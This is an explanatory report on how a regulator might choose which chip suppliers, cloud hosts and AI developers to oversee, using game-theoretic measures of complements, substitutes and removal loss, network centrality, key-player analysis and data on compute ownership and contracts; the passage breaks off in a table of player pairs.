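# Choosing which compute suppliers, cloud hosts and AI developers to oversee when they depend on one another

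## Why is it hard to choose whom to oversee when actors depend on one another?

Several kinds of firm together produce frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. Some firms design the chips and others manufacture them. Cloud hosts install the chips in data centres and rent them to developers, who use them to train and run the models. A government overseeing these firms has few inspectors and limited legal powers, so it has to choose which to watch and which to bind by rules.

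Because the firms need one another, how much any one of them matters depends on which others are present. This complicates the natural approach of scoring each firm for importance and starting at the top of the list. For example, a cloud company matters little if its customers could all move to a competitor tomorrow, but it matters a great deal if that competitor closes. Health agencies deciding whom to immunise and police deciding whom to arrest face the same difficulty, and part of the mathematics comes from their cases.

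### What each firm brings to a training run

Training, the stage at which a model learns from data, takes an enormous number of arithmetical operations. The computing capacity used to perform them is usually called compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) follows compute from chip design to the finished model. A chip designer determines how many operations the processor performs per second, how much memory it has and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. A chip factory then makes the processor, using printing machines so difficult to build that the most advanced kind took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Supply at this end of the chain is hard to expand quickly.

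Chips must be installed before they can train a model. This is done by the cloud host, a firm that rents out compute in its data centres. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) lists what a host adds to the chips: land, power, cooling, fast connections between chips, and remote access for the customer. At the time, large training runs needed tens of thousands of chips in one place, which explains why so many developers rented compute instead of building their own data centres. The developer chooses the model's structure, the data and the training procedure, then improves the trained model with further, cheaper rounds of adjustment. According to the OECD, each level of the compute supply chain often has only a few suppliers.

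Compute supplier, cloud host and AI developer are roles, and one firm can fill several of them. The Bank for International Settlements, a body owned by central banks, observes in *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (2026) that many of the largest AI firms are spreading into more layers of the chain as they grow. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, therefore treat the industry as a network of organisations. Each directed link runs from an upstream organisation, which provides something, to a downstream one, which uses it. A firm can be upstream in one relationship and downstream in another. Some chains form a loop, as when one company invests in a second, the second in a third, and the third in the first.

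A list of firms by layer doesn't show how they depend on one another. *The geography of AI firms* (2026), a working paper from the same bank, sorts 1,246 firms into five layers: compute, cloud, data tools, models and applications. With such a list, a regulator can count the cloud hosts but cannot tell which developers could switch from one host to another, which determines how important each host is.

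Firms inside the network may not know much more. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, point out that an organisation generally knows its direct suppliers but can be unaware of dealings further up the chain, and that regulators find it harder to monitor an AI system from end to end when the work is spread over many organisations. Their model covers datasets and AI models and leaves compute for later work, but the point plausibly applies to compute too. For example, a chip supplier knows which host bought its chips but may not know who is renting them.

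### Seeing, stopping and changing incentives

A regulator has to decide what it wants oversight to achieve before asking which actor is most important. It may want to see an activity, be able to stop it, or change the incentives of the people who carry it out. The best actor to oversee for one purpose can be a poor choice for another.

Cloud hosts and developers can give a regulator different information. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to observe than the other ingredients of AI, because large data centres are conspicuous and chips can be counted, while algorithms and data are intangible and easy to copy. But finding a data centre does not reveal which models it holds, and to learn that the regulator needs the owner's records. According to Heim and colleagues, a host can probably use billing records and basic technical data to distinguish the training of a large model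 from its everyday use, and can measure how much compute a job has consumed. Without access to the customer's code and data, the host cannot tell what data the developer used or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. The regulator can therefore learn from the host that a large run is under way, but has to go to the developer to find out whether the resulting model passed its tests.

Stopping an activity instead requires control over an input that it needs and cannot get elsewhere. Whoever possesses a chip can usually keep others from using it, by disconnecting it if necessary, but nobody can recall a published algorithm. In an emergency, a host is therefore better placed to stop the activity than a chip supplier, which can refuse new orders but no longer possesses the chips it has delivered. However, one host's refusal achieves little if the developer can rent from another.

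An actor can also have one of the two powers without the other for legal reasons. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) studied how states exploit central positions in economic networks. They call the ability to extract information from such a position the panopticon effect and the ability to cut others off the chokepoint effect. In the messaging system that banks use to arrange transfers, the United States and its allies together had both. In internet communications, the United States had only the panopticon effect. The important companies were within its reach, but it lacked domestic institutions that would let it demand that other states be cut out of the network. A regulator's power over a node therefore depends on its legal authority as well as the node's position in the network.

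In *The Key Player Problem*, Borgatti, a researcher on social networks, shows that the best nodes to monitor can differ from the best nodes to remove, even when the law plays no part. He distinguishes the set of nodes whose removal would most disrupt a network from the set best connected to everyone else, which is more useful for surveillance or spreading information. In a network of 63 suspected terrorists, the best three people to isolate were A, B and C, whose removal broke the network into seven pieces. The three who could reach everybody within two links were A, C and D. A regulator that could choose only three people, and used the list meant for the other purpose, would therefore get one of them wrong.

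Changing incentives is the least direct of the jobs. A regulator might subsidise a firm's security work or make the firm liable for damage. Whether a firm is a good target depends on how the rest of the network responds when that firm changes its behaviour, so the firm need not be well placed to observe others or block them.

Sastry and colleagues use similar categories, arguing that control over compute can improve visibility, the allocation of AI capabilities among actors, and enforcement. They acknowledge that these categories overlap, as when a government enforces a rule by withholding compute from an actor that broke it. Visibility corresponds to what this report calls seeing, and stopping is one means of enforcement. Changing the allocation of compute can alter incentives as well as block a particular run.

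### The worth of a group

To compare actors precisely, we need a way to describe what groups of them can do. Cooperative game theory, the mathematical study of what players can achieve together, uses a worth function v. It assigns each group S of actors a number v(S), which measures what S can achieve without anyone else. The empty group achieves nothing, so v(∅) = 0. The marginal contribution of actor i to a group S is the change in worth when i joins, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), where ∪ means "together with".

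A small invented industry will serve as the example. It has one chip supplier N, two clouds A and B, and three developers X, Y and Z. Each developer wants to complete one training run, and it succeeds if N and at least one cloud take part. Either cloud has room for all three runs. The worth of a group is the number of runs it can complete:

- v(S) is the number of developers in S, if S contains N and at least one of A and B;
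- v(S) = 0 otherwise.

The whole group achieves 3, while N, A and X together achieve 1. N and both clouds achieve 0 because they have no developer to train a model. The three developers and both clouds also achieve 0 because they have no chips. This simplified example treats every run as equally important and assumes that no run can use chips that N delivered earlier.

Two actors i and j are complements, relative to a group S that contains neither of them, if i adds more when j is already there:

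v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {j}) > v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

They are substitutes if the inequality runs the other way. Moving everything to one side gives a single number,

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S),

which is positive for complements and negative for substitutes. *A Game-Theoretic Algorithm for Link Prediction* (2019), following the game theorist Guillermo Owen, calls this kind of quantity the synergy of the two players. It stays the same when i and j trade places, so it makes no difference which of them one imagines arriving first. *Derivative of functions over lattices* (2007) puts the positive case in words: the pair together is worth more than the sum of what its members are worth separately.

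In the example, suppose S contains only developer X. Chip supplier N then adds one run if cloud A is present and none if A is absent, so the synergy between N and A is 1 and they are complements. If S instead contains N and X, cloud A adds one run if cloud B is absent and none if B is present, so the synergy between the two clouds is −1 and they are substitutes.

Synergy is defined relative to a group S, so it can change even when the two actors do not. Adding cloud B to S beside X lowers the synergy of N and A from 1 to 0, because N now adds one run whether or not A is there. B has made A dispensable, so A and N are no longer complements.

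*Complements and Substitutes in the Optimal Assignment Problem* (Shapley, 1958) contains an early version of this pattern. Shapley proved that when workers are matched to machines in the best way, a worker and a machine are complements, while two workers, or two machines, are substitutes. Developers and clouds resemble workers and machines, except that two developers in the invented industry are neither complements nor substitutes, because a cloud has room for everyone and X's run takes nothing away from Y's. Scarce compute would make them substitutes, like Shapley's workers. For example, if N and A were the only suppliers and A could host just one run, a second developer would add nothing.

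### Complements in output and complements in choice

Economists use a similar term, strategic complements, for something else. *Networks* (Jackson, Rogers and Zenou, 2016) defines the choices of people linked in a network as strategic complements when more activity by one person raises a neighbour's benefit from doing more as well, and as strategic substitutes when it lowers that benefit. Vaccination is an example of strategic substitutes, because the neighbours' immunity makes one's own injection less urgent. The distinction goes back to work on competition between firms, such as *Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer).

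Complements in the earlier sense concern output, as with chips and a data centre, neither of which can train a model without the other. Decisions are strategic complements when one actor doing more gives another more reason to do the same. Protection against model theft may be an example in AI. Heim and colleagues call the security efforts of hosts and developers complementary because a host's safeguards could prove ineffective if the developer is careless. If so, a developer that tightens its own security gives the host more reason to spend on guarding the data centre, because a thief can no longer get in more easily through the developer.

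Two firms can be related one way in output and another way in choice. Clouds A and B are substitutes in output, but the worth function doesn't show whether A's decision to build a new data centre makes B more or less keen to build. B might follow because it fears losing customers, or hold back because it expects lower rents.

The word "complements" applies to harmful activities as well as good ones. Jackson and colleagues stress this with the examples of studying and crime. Both can spread from friend to friend by the same feedback, but a government will want to encourage studying and discourage crime. To change incentives, then, a regulator has to know both whether firms' choices reinforce one another and whether it wants to encourage those choices.

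### What goes wrong when each actor gets its own score

Consider output again, and suppose that a regulator wants to rank the six actors. A reasonable score is the removal loss, the fall in total output when an actor drops out and the rest carry on. In the invented industry the losses are these:

| Actors removed | Runs still possible | Removal loss |
|---|---|---|
| N | 0 | 3 |
| A | 3 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 0 |
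| X, Y or Z (one of them) | 2 | 1 |
| A and B together | 0 | 3 |

Each score correctly measures what would happen if that actor alone disappeared. People go wrong when they read the scores as shares of importance or add them up to judge a group.

The six individual losses sum to 6, but the industry completes only 3 runs. The sum counts each run once for every actor that could prevent it, which here means twice, for N and for the developer that carries it out. If B shut down permanently, A would become indispensable too. Its score would rise from 0 to 3 and the total to 9, with output still at 3. A regulator who used these scores to divide a fixed amount of responsibility or inspection time would therefore count the same runs several times. Methods such as the Shapley value avoid this by dividing the total into shares that add up to it exactly.

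The opposite error occurs with the two clouds. Each scores 0, so a regulator working down the list would reach them last, after every developer, and might never reach them. Yet nothing gets trained without the two of them, and together they matter as much as the chip supplier.

Both errors follow from one identity. If L is the removal loss and S is everyone except i and j, then L(i) + L(j) − L(i and j together) equals the synergy of i and j relative to S. Complements have positive synergy, so their separate losses add up to more than the joint loss. For example, N and X score 3 and 1, but removing both loses only 3 runs. Substitutes have negative synergy, so their separate losses add up to less than the joint loss, by the full 3 runs in the case of the clouds.

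Borgatti describes the same problem in networks of people and calls it the group selection issue. In one example, two nodes are individually the best to delete for breaking up the network, but deleting both does no more damage than deleting one, because they connect the same third parties. Deleting one of them along with a node that looks much weaker does more. The problem also arises in surveillance. In another example, the two best-connected nodes each reach five others, but together they reach no more than either does alone. Pairing one of them with a node that reaches only three covers the whole network.

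The scores also depend on what counts as a single actor. If A and B turned out to have the same owner and the regulator counted them as one firm, that firm would score 3, although A and B had each scored 0 and the machines and customers had not changed. In their data, Cen and colleagues had to decide whether to count Google DeepMind as a separate actor or as part of Google, and they found no standard definition of an organisation to settle it.

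The remedy is to evaluate groups as well as individuals. With six actors this is easy, because there are only 63 groups to check. Real networks are larger. Cen and colleagues' map has 4,520 actors after filtering, which makes about ten million possible pairs and fifteen billion possible groups of three.

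## How do chip suppliers, cloud hosts and AI developers depend on one another today?

The invented industry has eight links, and the regulator knows all of them. In the real industry, most contracts are private, so researchers piece the network together from press reports, company filings and estimates of chip sales. News reports can show that two firms deal with each other, but researchers usually need a filing to learn how easily one could leave the other.

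### A map built from public documents

Cen and colleagues began with 36 firms that provide large AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the chip designer Nvidia. For every month from November 2022 to October 2026, their program searched Google for each firm's name alongside words such as "partnership", "investment" and "acquisition". They ran a language model twice on each of the more than 13,000 usable documents found, to list the pairs of organisations mentioned, the kind of relationship between them and its direction.

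The researchers then removed individual people, organisations that rarely appeared, relationships that had ended and relationships that were only competitive. They also merged repeated reports of the same relationship within a month. This left 4,520 actors and 37,472 links.

A check of the language model's work compared 50 randomly chosen relationships with the original pages and fully verified 45. Four could not be checked, for example because the page no longer existed, and in one the model had recorded a completed investment as a proposal. The model therefore probably rarely invented relationships. But the check did not cover the direction of the links, on which several measures of importance depend, and it could not detect missing relationships.

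### The leader depends on the measure

A measure of centrality scores each node by its position in the network. Cen and colleagues use five:

- Degree is the number of links an actor has.
- Betweenness measures how often an actor lies on the shortest route between two others.
- PageRank, which Google developed for web pages, gives a link more weight if it comes from an actor that is itself important. Imagine someone who follows links at random and now and then jumps to a random actor. The score is the share of time this person spends at each actor.
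- Two-hop descendants are the actors that one can reach by following one or two links downstream.
- SpringRank places actors on a scale from upstream to downstream. It treats each link as a spring that tries to hold the provider one step above the user, and looks for the positions that strain the springs least. In symbols, it picks scores s that minimise the sum of (sᵢ − sⱼ − 1)² over all links from i to j.

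These measures already disagree in the invented industry, where chip supplier N has a link to each cloud and each cloud has a link to each developer:

| Actor | Degree | Betweenness | PageRank | Two-hop descendants | SpringRank | Removal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 2 | 0 | 0.11 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| A or B | 4 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| X, Y or Z | 2 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

(PageRank assumes a random jump 15% of the time, and SpringRank sets the lowest score to zero.)

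The clouds rank highest by degree and betweenness, the developers by PageRank, and N by descendants and SpringRank. None of these five measures accounts for whether an actor can be replaced. The clouds are the best-connected actors, yet removing either one causes no loss. N ranks first on two of the measures and also has the largest removal loss, but that match is partly coincidence. If a second chip supplier with the same links as N joined the industry, N would keep its five descendants and its SpringRank of 2, but its removal loss would fall from 3 to 0.

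In the real network, too, different measures rank different companies first. Across supply, investment, ownership, partnership and a few other kinds of link, Google has the highest degree, at 1,345, and the highest betweenness. OpenAI has the highest PageRank, probably because many well-connected firms supply and finance it, and PageRank normally flows in the direction of the links. Nvidia has the most two-hop descendants, 1,817 to Google's 1,773. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for other firms, has the highest SpringRank but is not among the top 15 by degree.

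The four leaders come from more than one graph, however. Cen and colleagues calculated TSMC's score from supply links alone, and only for actors with a fairly large number of them. On supply links alone, Google has 1,019 descendants, Amazon 1,018 and Nvidia 1,017, which is effectively a tie. In the wider graph, supply links run from the supplier to the user, but links labeled "one-sided dependency" run from the user to the supplier, so a firm whose technology Nvidia relies on can count as Nvidia's descendant.

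Other measures exist, such as Katz-Bonacich centrality, which counts paths of every length and becomes useful when firms respond to one another's choices.

### Concentration, bridges and the choice of seed firms

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares. It equals 1 for a monopoly, and dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally large firms that would produce the same value. Cen and colleagues find an HHI of 0.054 for links concerning compute and hardware, so the 740 companies in this part of the network are as concentrated as about 18 equally large ones. For AI models, the index is 0.036, so the 1,204 companies are as concentrated as about 28 equally large ones.

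An actor's share here is its fraction of the reported relationships, counted once a month, rather than a market share in the usual sense. A relationship between two firms that is reported every month for a year therefore counts twelve times, however many chips they trade. Cen and colleagues expect that shares of revenue would show more concentration. They also conclude that concentration has risen over time, but their evidence is mixed. The share of links held by the top tenth of actors rose, but so did the equivalent number of equal firms, which should fall as a network becomes more concentrated.

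Cen and colleagues also looked for bridges, which are actors that connect different communities in the network. They used an algorithm to sort the actors into communities with many internal links, then counted each actor's neighbours outside its own community. Google had the most, with 574, followed by OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic. In compute and hardware, Nvidia came first with 165 and AMD second with 48. Cen and colleagues infer that the network is sensitive to the failure of such firms. The count alone doesn't establish this, because a bridge matters much less if another firm connects the same communities, as clouds A and B do for N and the developers.

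The biggest weakness is the choice of starting firms. The top 15 actors by degree are all among the 36 whose names the program searched for. Nvidia was one of those names, but AMD, TSMC, Oracle and Broadcom were not, so at least part of Nvidia's lead over AMD may come from the search. The same choice could make TSMC look further upstream in SpringRank than it is, because documents about model providers are more likely to mention the chips TSMC makes for the industry than the machines and materials it buys. Also, about 80% of the links rest on a single document, and missing links can change a ranking.

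The map is better for finding relationships that a regulator should look into than for deciding which firm matters most, because its links count reports of relationships. They don't show how many chips or how much money changed hands, or whether the buyer could have used another supplier.

### Who owns the compute and who uses it

The research institute Epoch AI estimates the number of AI chips from chip makers' sales, company disclosures and analysts' estimates. It converts different chips into a common unit, the computing power of one Nvidia H100. By this measure, five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together held just over 5%, not counting smuggled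 chips or compute they rented abroad.

Ownership figures almost entirely leave out OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most important developers, because they own very few of the chips they use and Epoch AI credits rented chips to the host. Epoch AI therefore published separate estimates of chip use in September 2026. It estimated that at the end of 2025, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, which SpaceX acquired in February 2026) 0.6 million.

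The order at the top is uncertain because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives overlapping 90% ranges of 1.3 to 2.2 million for OpenAI and 1.0 to 2.5 million for Google DeepMind. The quality of the evidence also varies widely. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that OpenAI disclosed the electrical power of its data centres, but the figure for Anthropic relies mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI estimated its competitor's capacity. For Google and Meta, the main difficulty is guessing how much compute goes to the AI lab rather than to other work, such as choosing advertisements.

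A company that owns a lot of compute doesn't necessarily host much frontier AI. The five developers together probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Meta owned about 10% of the world's compute but had no cloud business. A developer that uses a lot of compute also doesn't necessarily do a lot of training. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half of its compute for research and training and the rest to run models for customers.

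### Who rents from whom

Epoch AI's documentation names the main hosts and chips of the five developers. Company filings and Cen and colleagues' dataset add further hosts and the investments that tie suppliers to their customers. Two chips in the table need explaining: the TPU is Google's own AI chip and Trainium is Amazon's. CoreWeave and Nebius are cloud companies that specialise in AI. The documented ties, as of autumn 2026, are these:

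| Developer | Hosts | Chips | Investment ties with suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave; newer deals with Google and Amazon | Mainly Nvidia; deals for AMD, Trainium and a custom Broadcom chip | Microsoft has invested; Nvidia planned to in February 2026 |
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX, CoreWeave | Trainium, TPU, Nvidia, AMD | Google, Amazon and Microsoft own shares; Nvidia pledged money |
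| Google DeepMind | Google | TPU, Nvidia | Google owns it |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta; deals with Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius | Nvidia, AMD | Meta owns it |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX; Oracle as of 2024 | Nvidia | SpaceX owns it; Nvidia has invested |
| Cohere (a smaller Canadian developer) | Oracle as of 2024 | AMD, under a 2025 partnership | Oracle has invested |

The table is incomplete. For example, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, found two more Anthropic hosts, Nscale and Lambda, in a draft of the company's filing. Chinese developers are missing because Epoch AI puts all Chinese chip owners into one category. Even the size of a well-covered deal can be unclear. In February 2026, press reports put Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI at anywhere from roughly $20 billion to as much as $100 billion.

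Nvidia resembles chip supplier N in that all five of the largest developers use its chips. But Anthropic and Google DeepMind also use many other chips, so they would still have a source of chips if Nvidia stopped selling.

SpaceX both owns an AI developer and acts as a cloud host. In May 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, one of its two large data centres in Memphis, to Anthropic, which competes with that developer. Google was due to begin renting 110,000 chips from SpaceX in October 2026. SpaceX and CoreWeave are not among the five hyperscalers, so a regulator that watched only those five would miss a substantial part of Anthropic's compute.

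### How easily a developer could switch

In the invented industry, a developer can move from cloud A to cloud B at no cost. Anthropic, a real developer, can also move work from one host to another, but it may have to pay both. According to its filing for a stock market listing, it has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110.0 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). It can end these agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*).

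Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX are much easier to end. They cover up to $120.5 billion of compute into 2029, but after initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. A network map would show Google and SpaceX each linked to Anthropic, but not that SpaceX's link could disappear within months. SpaceX may also want the chips back. According to a SpaceX filing quoted in Willison (2026), the company was training its next model, Grok 5, in one of the data centres where it rents capacity to Anthropic.

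Anthropic has built software that distributes work among four kinds of chip and several cloud hosts, which reduces its dependence on any one supplier, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. This lets one host substitute for another, but only if it has spare capacity. Epoch AI estimates that one Amazon campus in Indiana, which Amazon reportedly built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or around 40% of all the compute Anthropic used. Finding that much spare capacity would have been hard in 2026, when supply was tight and Epoch AI estimated that rental prices had risen about 30% by May.

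Limited capacity changes the removal losses. Suppose each cloud in the invented industry could host only two runs instead of three. Losing cloud A would then stop one run instead of none, and losing both clouds would still stop all three. The clouds would still be substitutes, but neither would be dispensable. The links would not change, so the five centrality scores would stay the same.

Cloud hosts also depend on their customers. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that Trainium2 chips made up half of Anthropic's capacity. If so, Anthropic was using about 58% of the Trainium2 capacity Amazon had installed. Amazon could not easily have found another customer of that size for its own chip.

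### Investment as a second kind of dependence

Several suppliers also finance the developers that buy from them. Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, which in October 2025 committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a month later Microsoft pledged to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

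Cloud hosts provide some of their funding only if the AI developer keeps expanding. Zinner describes an agreement under which Amazon provides Anthropic with up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches agreed amounts of compute capacity. Google offers up to $20 billion more, subject to revenue targets and to conditions in other compute agreements. A dispute about hosting could therefore also cut off a developer's funding when it needs money to move to another host.

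These ties make it harder to decide what counts as a single actor. The agreements limit Google to 14.99% of Anthropic and Amazon to 12%, although each investor can waive its own limit. The shares Google bought in 2026 carry no votes. Counting Google and Anthropic as one actor would overstate Google's control, but counting them as unrelated would leave out Google's roles as Anthropic's host, chip supplier, shareholder, customer and competitor.

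Chip suppliers also have financial ties to cloud hosts and AI developers. Nvidia holds a 9.3% stake in Nebius, which rents compute to Meta. Broadcom, which helps produce Google's TPUs, has guaranteed $29 billion of the roughly $35 billion in debt of a company set up to buy those chips and lease them to Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. By November 2026, Anthropic's total purchase and lease obligations came to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). If Anthropic could not pay, both its chip suppliers and its hosts would lose money.

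## Which actor or group would reduce total activity most if removed?

The worth function of the invented industry treats a firm as either present or absent. Real firms also choose how much to do, and they respond to one another's choices. If a large cloud host closed, its customers might plan fewer training runs and its suppliers might expand more slowly, so total investment could fall by much more than the host's own budget. Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006), in *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted*, derived a formula for how much total activity falls when one player disappears and everyone else adjusts. They call the player whose removal causes the largest fall the key player. One application is criminal networks, in which offenders learn from their friends, but the formula covers any activity in which one actor's effort encourages another's.

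### A game in which neighbours encourage each other

Each player i chooses an amount of activity xᵢ, which cannot be negative. If X is the total activity of all players, player i's payoff is

uᵢ = αxᵢ − ½(β − γ)xᵢ² − γxᵢX + λxᵢ Σⱼ gᵢⱼxⱼ

α is the benefit of the first small amount of activity, and β reduces the benefit of each further unit. The γ term represents rivalry, in which everyone's activity lowers everyone's returns. The λ term represents encouragement, with gᵢⱼ equal to 1 if player j's activity raises player i's returns and 0 otherwise. Economists call such payoffs linear-quadratic. For other smooth payoffs, the results below are approximations.

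In AI, xᵢ could be the amount a firm invests in a year. When a cloud host builds a data centre, a developer can get more out of its research budget, so there is a link from the host's investment to the developer's returns. Rival developers crowd each other out by competing for customers, engineers and electricity. The game assumes the same rivalry between every pair of firms, so apart from the benefit of any link, a host and a developer crowd each other out as much as two developers do. This is plausible for electricity, which they all need, but less so for customers.

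Player i does best at the point where a little more activity no longer raises the payoff. Setting the derivative of uᵢ to zero gives

βxᵢ = α − γX + λ Σⱼ gᵢⱼxⱼ

The amount α − γX is the same for everyone, so players differ only through their neighbours. If we write a = λ/β for the strength of encouragement, each player's activity is (α − γX)/β multiplied by a score bᵢ, where

bᵢ = 1 + a Σⱼ gᵢⱼbⱼ

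In matrix notation, b = (I − aG)⁻¹**1**, where G is the table of links, I is the identity matrix and **1** is a column of ones. The score bᵢ is player i's Katz-Bonacich centrality, and each player's equilibrium activity is proportional to it. Adding up all players' activity and solving for X gives X = αB/(β + γB), where B is the sum of the scores.

An example with two linked players and a = 0.2 shows why this score counts paths. Each player starts with an activity of 1, adds 0.2 in response to the other's activity, then adds 0.04 in response to the other's increase, and so on, for a total of 1.25. Each addition corresponds to a path that is one link longer and has a times the weight of the previous path. Paths can cross the same link repeatedly because the players keep responding to each other's increases.

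If a were 1 or more, these two players' responses would never die down and the game would have no equilibrium. In a larger network the limit on a is usually lower, because each player responds to several others at once. In general, a times the largest eigenvalue of G must be less than 1. This eigenvalue measures how quickly the number of paths grows as they get longer. *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (2025) explains that such a condition stops the players' influence on one another from outweighing the rising cost of effort.

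### The removal loss of one player

Let M = (I − aG)⁻¹. Its entry mᵢⱼ is the combined weight of all paths from i to j, and the entries in row i sum to bᵢ. Removing player i eliminates every path that includes i, so B falls by the combined weight of those paths.

To find this weight, cut each path at the point where it first reaches i. From there it can continue along any path that starts at i, and those weigh bᵢ in total. Before the cut, it must be a path that ends at i without having visited i earlier. If links run both ways, all the paths that end at i also weigh bᵢ, but many of them visit i several times. Dividing by mᵢᵢ, the weight of all paths from i back to itself, leaves only the first arrivals. Multiplying the two parts gives the loss:

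cᵢ = bᵢ²/mᵢᵢ

Ballester and colleagues call cᵢ the intercentrality of player i. It includes the player's own activity and the activity the player causes in others, so the busiest player is not necessarily the key player.

Their example has eleven players. Players 2 to 6 are all linked to one another, and so are players 7 to 11. Player 1 connects the two groups through links to 2 and 6 on one side and to 7 and 11 on the other. With no rivalry and α = β, activity equals the centrality score:

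| | Player 1 | Players 2, 6, 7 and 11 | The other six players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of links | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Activity at a = 0.1 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 1.72 |
| Removal loss at a = 0.1 | 2.92 | 3.28 | 2.79 |
| Activity at a = 0.2 | 8.33 | 9.17 | 7.78 |
| Removal loss at a = 0.2 | 41.67 | 40.33 | 32.67 |

Player 2 is busier than player 1 in both cases, but is the key player only at a = 0.1. When encouragement is weak, long paths hardly count, so the key player is the one whose removal leaves the fewest links. Removing player 2 leaves 19 links, compared with 20 for player 1. When encouragement is strong, many of the important paths cross from one group to the other, and player 1 is on all of those. More of player 2's paths return to player 2 itself (m₂₂ is 2.08, while m₁₁ is 1.67). Player 1 becomes the key player when a reaches about 0.19.

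A regulator would therefore need to know how strongly linked actors encourage one another's activity, as well as which actors are linked. Public maps of the AI industry do not give this strength, a. Uncertainty about a matters most near its upper limit, which is about 0.227 in this network because the largest eigenvalue is about 4.40. Total activity rises from 19.6 at a = 0.1 to 91.7 at a = 0.2.

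However, choosing the wrong player makes little difference here. At a = 0.2, removing player 2 achieves 97% of the reduction in total activity that removing player 1 does, and removing a random player achieves 87% on average. Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2004), in *Who's Who in Crime Networks. Wanted the Key Player*, proved that removing the key player has a larger advantage over removing a random one when the reduction varies more from player to player. In a star-shaped network, where one central player is linked to all the others, the centre is always the key player, so the planner can identify it without knowing how many others there are.

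Rivalry can greatly reduce the benefit of removing any player, but it does not change the ranking, since X rises whenever B does. Suppose γ is half of λ, so linked players still encourage each other on balance. At a = 0.2, removing player 1 then lowers total activity by about 8%, compared with 45% without rivalry, because the others face less competition and do more. Similarly, if a regulator closed an AI developer, its competitors could hire its engineers, serve its customers and rent the chips it had been using.

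### One-way encouragement in the invented industry

Links need not run both ways. A new data centre may make research more profitable for a small developer whose own budget is too small to affect the host's plans. The paths that start at i then weigh something different from those that end at i, and the formula becomes

cᵢ = bᵢ × (Σⱼ mⱼᵢ)/mᵢᵢ

The score bᵢ still gives player i's activity, and the sum Σⱼ mⱼᵢ measures how much total activity rises if player i becomes slightly keener to act. A player has a large removal loss if it is very active and others respond strongly to it.

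Suppose that in the invented industry, investment by chip supplier N encourages investment by both clouds, investment by each cloud encourages investment by all three developers, and there is no encouragement in the other direction. With a = 0.2 and no rivalry, total activity is 7.84. No path returns to the actor where it started, so mᵢᵢ is 1 for every actor.

| Actor | Activity bᵢ | Influence Σⱼ mⱼᵢ | Removal loss in activity | Removal loss in training runs |
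|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 1.00 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 3 |
| A or B | 1.20 | 1.60 | 1.92 | 0 |
| X, Y or Z | 1.48 | 1.00 | 1.48 | 1 |

The clouds now rank first and N second, even though losing N would stop every training run and losing one cloud would stop none. N would overtake the clouds only if a exceeded two thirds. If encouragement ran in both directions, N would be in the same position as a developer, since each would be linked only to the two clouds. The removal loss would then be 3.79 for N or a developer and 5.67 for a cloud.

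These results differ from those of the worth function because in this game every player would do something even with no neighbours. Without N, the developers in the table still have an activity of 1.40 each, which makes no sense if activity means training models and there are no chips. Customers of cloud A also cannot move to cloud B in this game. The game is therefore a poor guide to what would stop if a supplier suddenly failed. It suits activities that a firm could carry on alone but does more of when its partners do more, such as research or long-term investment.

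### Why the best pair can leave out the key player

If the regulator can remove two of the eleven players at a = 0.2, the obvious method is to remove the key player, recalculate, and then remove the key player of the remaining network. The first key player is player 1. Removing player 1 leaves two separate groups of five in which everyone is equally important, so any remaining player, such as player 2, can be removed next. Removing players 1 and 2 reduces total activity from 91.7 to 35.0. Removing players 2 and 7 instead would reduce it to 24.4.

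The 2004 paper by Ballester and colleagues gives the removal loss for every type of pair:

| Pair removed | Position of the two players | Removal loss | Activity left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 7 | Both linked to player 1, in different groups | 67.2 | 24.4 |
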